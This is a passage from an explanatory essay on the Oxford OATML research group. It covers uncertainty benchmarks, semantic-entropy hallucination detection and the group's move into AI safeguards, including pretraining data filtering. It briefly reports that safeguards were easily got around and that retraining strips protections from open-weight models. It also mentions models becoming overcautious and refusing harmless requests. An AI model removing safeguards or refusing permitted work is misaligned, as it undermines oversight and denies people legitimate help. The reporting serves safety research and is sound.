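With no referral, every model in the table scores better on the Indian scans than on the American ones. Nearly all the methods met the British National Health Service's minimum standard for automated screening on the Indian scans, while only the dropout methods met it on the American ones. A hospital that checked only these results might have used the models. But for most methods, AUC fell as the doctor took more of the uncertain cases, because the models assigned low uncertainty to many of the scans they got wrong, and those scans never reached the doctor.

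Much of this doesn't show up in accuracy. For Monte Carlo dropout on the Indian scans, accuracy rose slightly, from 86.8% to 88.2%, when 70% of the scans were referred. Both figures can be right if most of the remaining scans belong to one class and the model is confidently wrong about many of the few in the other.

The mean-field method held up best of the four in India, though it was the weakest on US scans. In 2019 Filos and colleagues had found that referral still helped dropout on Indian scans, raising its AUC from 74.0 to 79.9 at 50% referral. The two studies used different networks and image processing, so it is unclear why their results differ. Whatever the reason, a hospital could not have used the US results to pick a safe method for India.

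### The 2021 challenges and the promised toolbox

OATML helped to run two public challenges at NeurIPS in 2021, led by Gal, Neil Band, Farquhar and outside collaborators. For the Shifts Challenge, which went beyond images, *Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) assembled data from industrial services for three tasks: forecasting weather, translating text and predicting the movement of vehicles around a self-driving car. The test data for each task differed from the training data in ways that had arisen in real use, and entrants had to supply uncertainty estimates with their predictions. *Shifts 2.0* (2022) extended the collection.

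The other challenge was more theoretical. The group described it in *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021). Entrants tried to match the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples from something close to the true posterior, using less computation. The winning team received $3,000.

Gal's fellowship was also meant to produce an open-source toolbox of models from the competitions, which companies could use without expert knowledge of AI and which researchers and industry would maintain themselves. The open tests and some of the toolbox exist. Band and colleagues released trained models and code for each method they compared, as part of Google's Uncertainty Baselines collection. Most of that code came from the researchers themselves and their Google colleagues, not from competitors. In their acknowledgements, they thank Google and Intel Labs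 for computing but don't mention the Turing AI Fellowship, so it is hard to say how much of the work the fellowship paid for.

There is less evidence of use by industry. Gal's page on the group's website describes his uncertainty tools as widely deployed in industry and academia, including at NASA. This does not show that companies adopted the code from the challenges, because the claim covers his work since Cambridge, and Monte Carlo dropout was already in use before the fellowship began. Companies also had a reason for caution, since most of the methods in the toolbox had failed in the retinopathy tests when the patients and cameras changed.

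## From Bayesian deep learning to large language models and AI safety

In the retinopathy tests, a safe model was one whose uncertainty estimates identified the scans it was likely to get wrong. Most of OATML's early safety work, and some of its newest, is about flagging possible mistakes in this way. But since 2023, many of its papers have been about safeguards, which are measures that make it hard for people to use a system to cause harm.

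A language model can give correct instructions for making a weapon and be rightly confident in them, so good uncertainty estimates don't prevent misuse. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still make up the dose of a drug.

### What the group published in 2020 and in 2025–26

In September 2020 OATML listed six papers by its members that NeurIPS had accepted. Four were about Bayesian methods or uncertainty, including one on training classifiers whose confidence matches their accuracy and one on recognising when an estimate of a treatment's effect is unreliable. The fifth checked how robust estimates of the effects of Covid-19 measures were, and the sixth was about designing neural networks automatically. None was about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

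In July 2026, Gal's page on the group's website listed fifteen papers from 2025–26. The table sorts both lists by main subject, though a few papers would fit more than one row.

| Main subject | NeurIPS 2020 | Gal's page, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian methods and uncertainty, outside LLMs | 4 | 1 |
| Uncertainty of LLMs | 0 | 2 |
| Attacks and safeguards | 0 | 6 |
| Other work on LLMs | 0 | 2 |
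| Science and health, outside LLMs | 1 | 3 |
| Other machine learning methods | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 15 |

The lists are not strictly comparable, because one covers the whole group at a single conference and the other covers only papers with Gal as an author. The second list, of fifteen papers, also omits at least three security papers he co-wrote, which appear on OATML's *AI safety and AI for Good* page. But the change is too large to result from how the lists were made. Ten of the fifteen papers are about LLMs or systems built on them.

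The group's two best-known applied studies came in between. The Covid-19 study, published in *Science* in 2020, involved researchers from nine universities. The disease-variant study, published in *Nature* in 2021, used generative models of evolutionary data.

### Measuring uncertainty about meaning

The dog-breed classifier in Gal's thesis chose from a fixed list, so it was easy to check whether its outputs agreed from one pass to the next. An LLM can word the same answer in many ways. A method that measures variation in wording would count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers and wrongly rate the model as uncertain.

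*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measured variation in meaning instead. Its four authors were all at OATML, and it appeared in *Nature*. The method was meant to detect confabulations, the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so the same model may well answer differently if run again. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a similar wrong one.

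1. Put the same question to the model several times, with its randomness set high enough for the answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. GPT-3.5 judged this in the main experiments, because its judgements agreed well with people's.
3. Estimate the probability P(c) of each meaning c. The full method adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group. A simpler "discrete" version uses the group's share of the answers, so it also works on models whose owners do not reveal the probabilities.
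4. Take the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

With ten answers and the discrete version, the calculation goes like this:

| How the ten answers divide | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Two meanings, 8 and 2 | −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 | about 0.50 |
| Five meanings, 2 each | −5 × 0.2 ln 0.2 | about 1.61 |

The highest possible score with ten answers is about 2.30, when no two of them mean the same thing.

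The weights stay fixed from run to run, unlike in Monte Carlo dropout, and the variation comes only from how the model picks each next word. Gal had separated model uncertainty from noise in the data in his thesis, but Farquhar and colleagues did not try to. A high score can mean that the model lacks knowledge, or just that the question has several reasonable answers.

They tested the method on six open models from 2023 and five sets of questions, ranging from trivia to school arithmetic. Their main measure was the AUROC, the same statistic as the AUC in the retinopathy tests. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. A classifier trained on examples of right and wrong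 answers, which semantic entropy doesn't need, scored 0.687 and got worse when the new questions differed from its training examples.

Those models are long out of date. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that asking a model about its own answer seemed to work better with larger models, so the gap may have narrowed since. The grouping can also go wrong. For a question about when a television service launched, it separated answers giving only the year from those giving the full date, so it flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

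### A test on medical questions

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, tried the method on a harder subject. Most of the team worked in Oxford's women's health department, while Jannik Kossen, Lin Li and Gal were from OATML. They started with 1,824 questions based on the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so they should not have been in the training data of GPT-4o, the model they tested. The team removed questions that needed an image or table or did not suit a short answer, which left 1,644 in the preprint.

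GPT-4o answered each question ten times and was right on about half of them. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, a standard measure that is high when a model gives low probabilities to its own words. Three specialists then checked a random 105 questions by hand. Based on their judgements instead of the automatic marking, the AUROC was 0.97 for semantic entropy and 0.57 for perplexity.

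The 0.97 probably overstates the method's performance. The specialists saw the answers grouped by meaning, so they knew how consistent the model had been when they judged its accuracy. They also found that the grouping was fully correct for only 30% of the questions. The 0.76 is more reliable because it comes from a far larger sample, although it also has a small bias. The automatic marking counted an answer as wrong whenever the largest groups tied, and ties tend to occur when semantic entropy is high. Accuracy was 50% under this rule and 51% under the rule for perplexity, so the bias is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

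Semantic entropy cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because ten copies of a wrong answer score 0, just as ten copies of the right one do. Where all ten answers had the same meaning, the specialists judged 90.48% correct, which would fit 19 of 21 questions. The rest were wrong despite having the best possible score. Farquhar and colleagues had said that their method does not help with errors learned from bad training data or with systematic failures of reasoning. These may be the worst errors to miss in medicine, since a doctor who asks again will get the same answer.

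*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes one response, which is to combine semantic entropy with a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct. The classifier can in principle catch consistent errors, but training it requires examples of right and wrong answers, and it may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions.

### Gal's work for the government

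The group's move into safeguards coincided with Gal's work for the British government. On 7 September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023) announced that he would join as Research Director and keep his post at Oxford. The Taskforce was a new unit in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set up to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI models independently of the companies that make them. When its chair arrived that June, the department had one researcher with experience of such models. Christ Church's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce* describes Gal as the first Research Director and cites his work on Bayesian deep learning.

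By May 2024 the Taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute (AISI), with more than 30 technical researchers. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) lists Gal as one of three research directors, with Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield. AISI's first published tests covered four areas, including safeguards, and found that even basic methods could get around the safeguards built into the models. AISI took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. Gal's University of Oxford page now describes him as a former research director and an expert adviser to AISI, but does not give the date he changed roles.

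According to the same page, Gal founded the Safeguards team. OATML's *Xander Davies* page describes Davies as a member of AISI's founding team who "founded and led the adversarial ML team (Safeguards Analysis)". Both accounts probably describe one team that Davies ran and Gal oversaw as director. Davies became a doctoral student in OATML in 2024, with Gal as one of his two supervisors. The *Xander Davies* page of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as Safeguards Team Lead at AISI.

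This overlap makes it hard to say how much of the safeguards research is the group's own. Davies co-wrote three of the six papers on attacks and safeguards in the table. The group's safety page lists four more recent papers that name him but not Gal as an author, so a count of OATML's publications partly measures the output of AISI and its other partners. Most of these papers test safeguards by attacking them, to find weaknesses that developers can fix.

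Mindermann moved from the group into government advice by another route. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sören Mindermann* page, he became scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, which 33 nations and intergovernmental organisations backed. AISI provided the report's secretariat.

The group's May 2024 advertisement for a postdoc in "Foundational AI Safety" covered both kinds of safety. The University of Oxford asked for experience with generative AI and a background in Bayesian machine learning, security or general deep learning. The challenges it listed included robustness and "intractable probabilistic inference", the problem that had led Gal to the dropout method.

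Lin Li's work combines the two. Li helped test semantic entropy in women's health and, with Gal, won the Coefficient Giving grant for work on safeguards. According to the University of Oxford, that project also tries to avoid a side effect of safety training, where models become so cautious that they refuse harmless requests.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of a model

Open-weight models are the hardest to safeguard, because anyone can download and change their trained parameters. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor what goes in and out. But once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can retrain the model to remove the safeguards its developers added. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported in *Deep Ignorance* that existing safeguards of this kind consistently failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. The researchers instead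 tried to keep the model from learning hazardous material.

The team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research organisation), AISI and OATML, with Gal and Davies listed under both AISI and OATML. Christ Church's *OPEN-SOURCE AI SAFETY* (2025) calls Gal the senior author. The paper's own contribution statement credits the original idea to Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and names Gal as one of three advisers, so this was a collaboration that included OATML rather than the group's own project.

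O'Brien and colleagues chose biology as their test case and built a two-stage filter. The first stage searches every document for listed terms and passes those containing at least two to the second stage, a small language model trained to separate hazardous material from ordinary biology. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some were trained on filtered text and one on the full collection, so any difference between them should come from the missing documents.

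The strongest version of the filter, which used the word list alone, removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training text and 9.36% from a smaller final batch. A word list cannot distinguish a dangerous paper from a harmless one on the same subject, and O'Brien and colleagues say that they deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Christ Church's account therefore overstates the filter's precision when it describes this as removing "only the relevant materials".

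They measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on this set, compared with 25% for guessing at random. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version that does not show the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version.

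The filtered models also still lacked most of this knowledge after retraining. O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps, and found them more than ten times as resistant to learning it as models with the best protections added after training. Retraining on unrelated, harmless text quickly weakened the added protections but left the filtered models unchanged. Ordinary users often adapt open models to their own work, so they could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

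They saw no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology. This is good evidence that the filter did no broad damage, but weaker evidence that nothing useful was lost, because the filter discarded about one document in twelve and standard tests cover only part of what a model might have learned from those documents.

The protection has limits, most of which O'Brien and colleagues state themselves:

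- A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in front of it, for instance through a search tool. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but no combination withstood everything they tried.
- 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and a person able to retrain a model at all could probably go on for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power, but have not tested this.
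- The models were small, weaker than others of their size, and without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Multiple-choice questions also measure knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a dangerous project.
- Filtering seems to suit precise facts, which come from relatively few documents. Other researchers had less success using it to prevent general tendencies such as toxic language.

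Later work has begun to address model size. *DETER* (2026) cites a finding by Rathi and Radford that filtering individual tokens, rather than whole documents, becomes more effective in larger models. Filtering is also the paper's main baseline for a method that uses the excluded text to make a model harder to retrain on the subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends filtering to models that learn from proteins instead of text.

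### How complete the change was

Members of OATML were interested in the risks of advanced AI well before 2023. The postdoc funded by the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2018–19 is an early hint, though the funding source does not establish what the research was about. The students' activities are clearer signs. In March 2021 Tim Rudner released a series of papers explaining AI safety to non-experts, and in June 2022 Brauner gave talks and workshops on risks from advanced AI, according to OATML. Gal's appointment probably gave this existing interest more people and a more practical direction.

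The group also still works on its older subjects. Sergio Calvo Ordoñez, Gal and others recently worked on a Bayesian method that needs little computation and treats only a network's last layer as uncertain. The method understates model uncertainty, a fault Gal had acknowledged in his own method a decade earlier, and they devised a correction that provably never lowers the estimate. In July 2025 OATML released code for a paper by Freddie Bickford Smith on rethinking the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Other papers from 2025–26 cover new materials, the structure of crystals and planets around other stars.

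OATML's own labels make the distinction even less clear. Its safety page lists work on LLM safeguards alongside the retinopathy benchmark, self-driving cars and flood maps. The newest entry, from October 2026, is a system that forecasts the impact of landslides in Nepal up to 14 days ahead.
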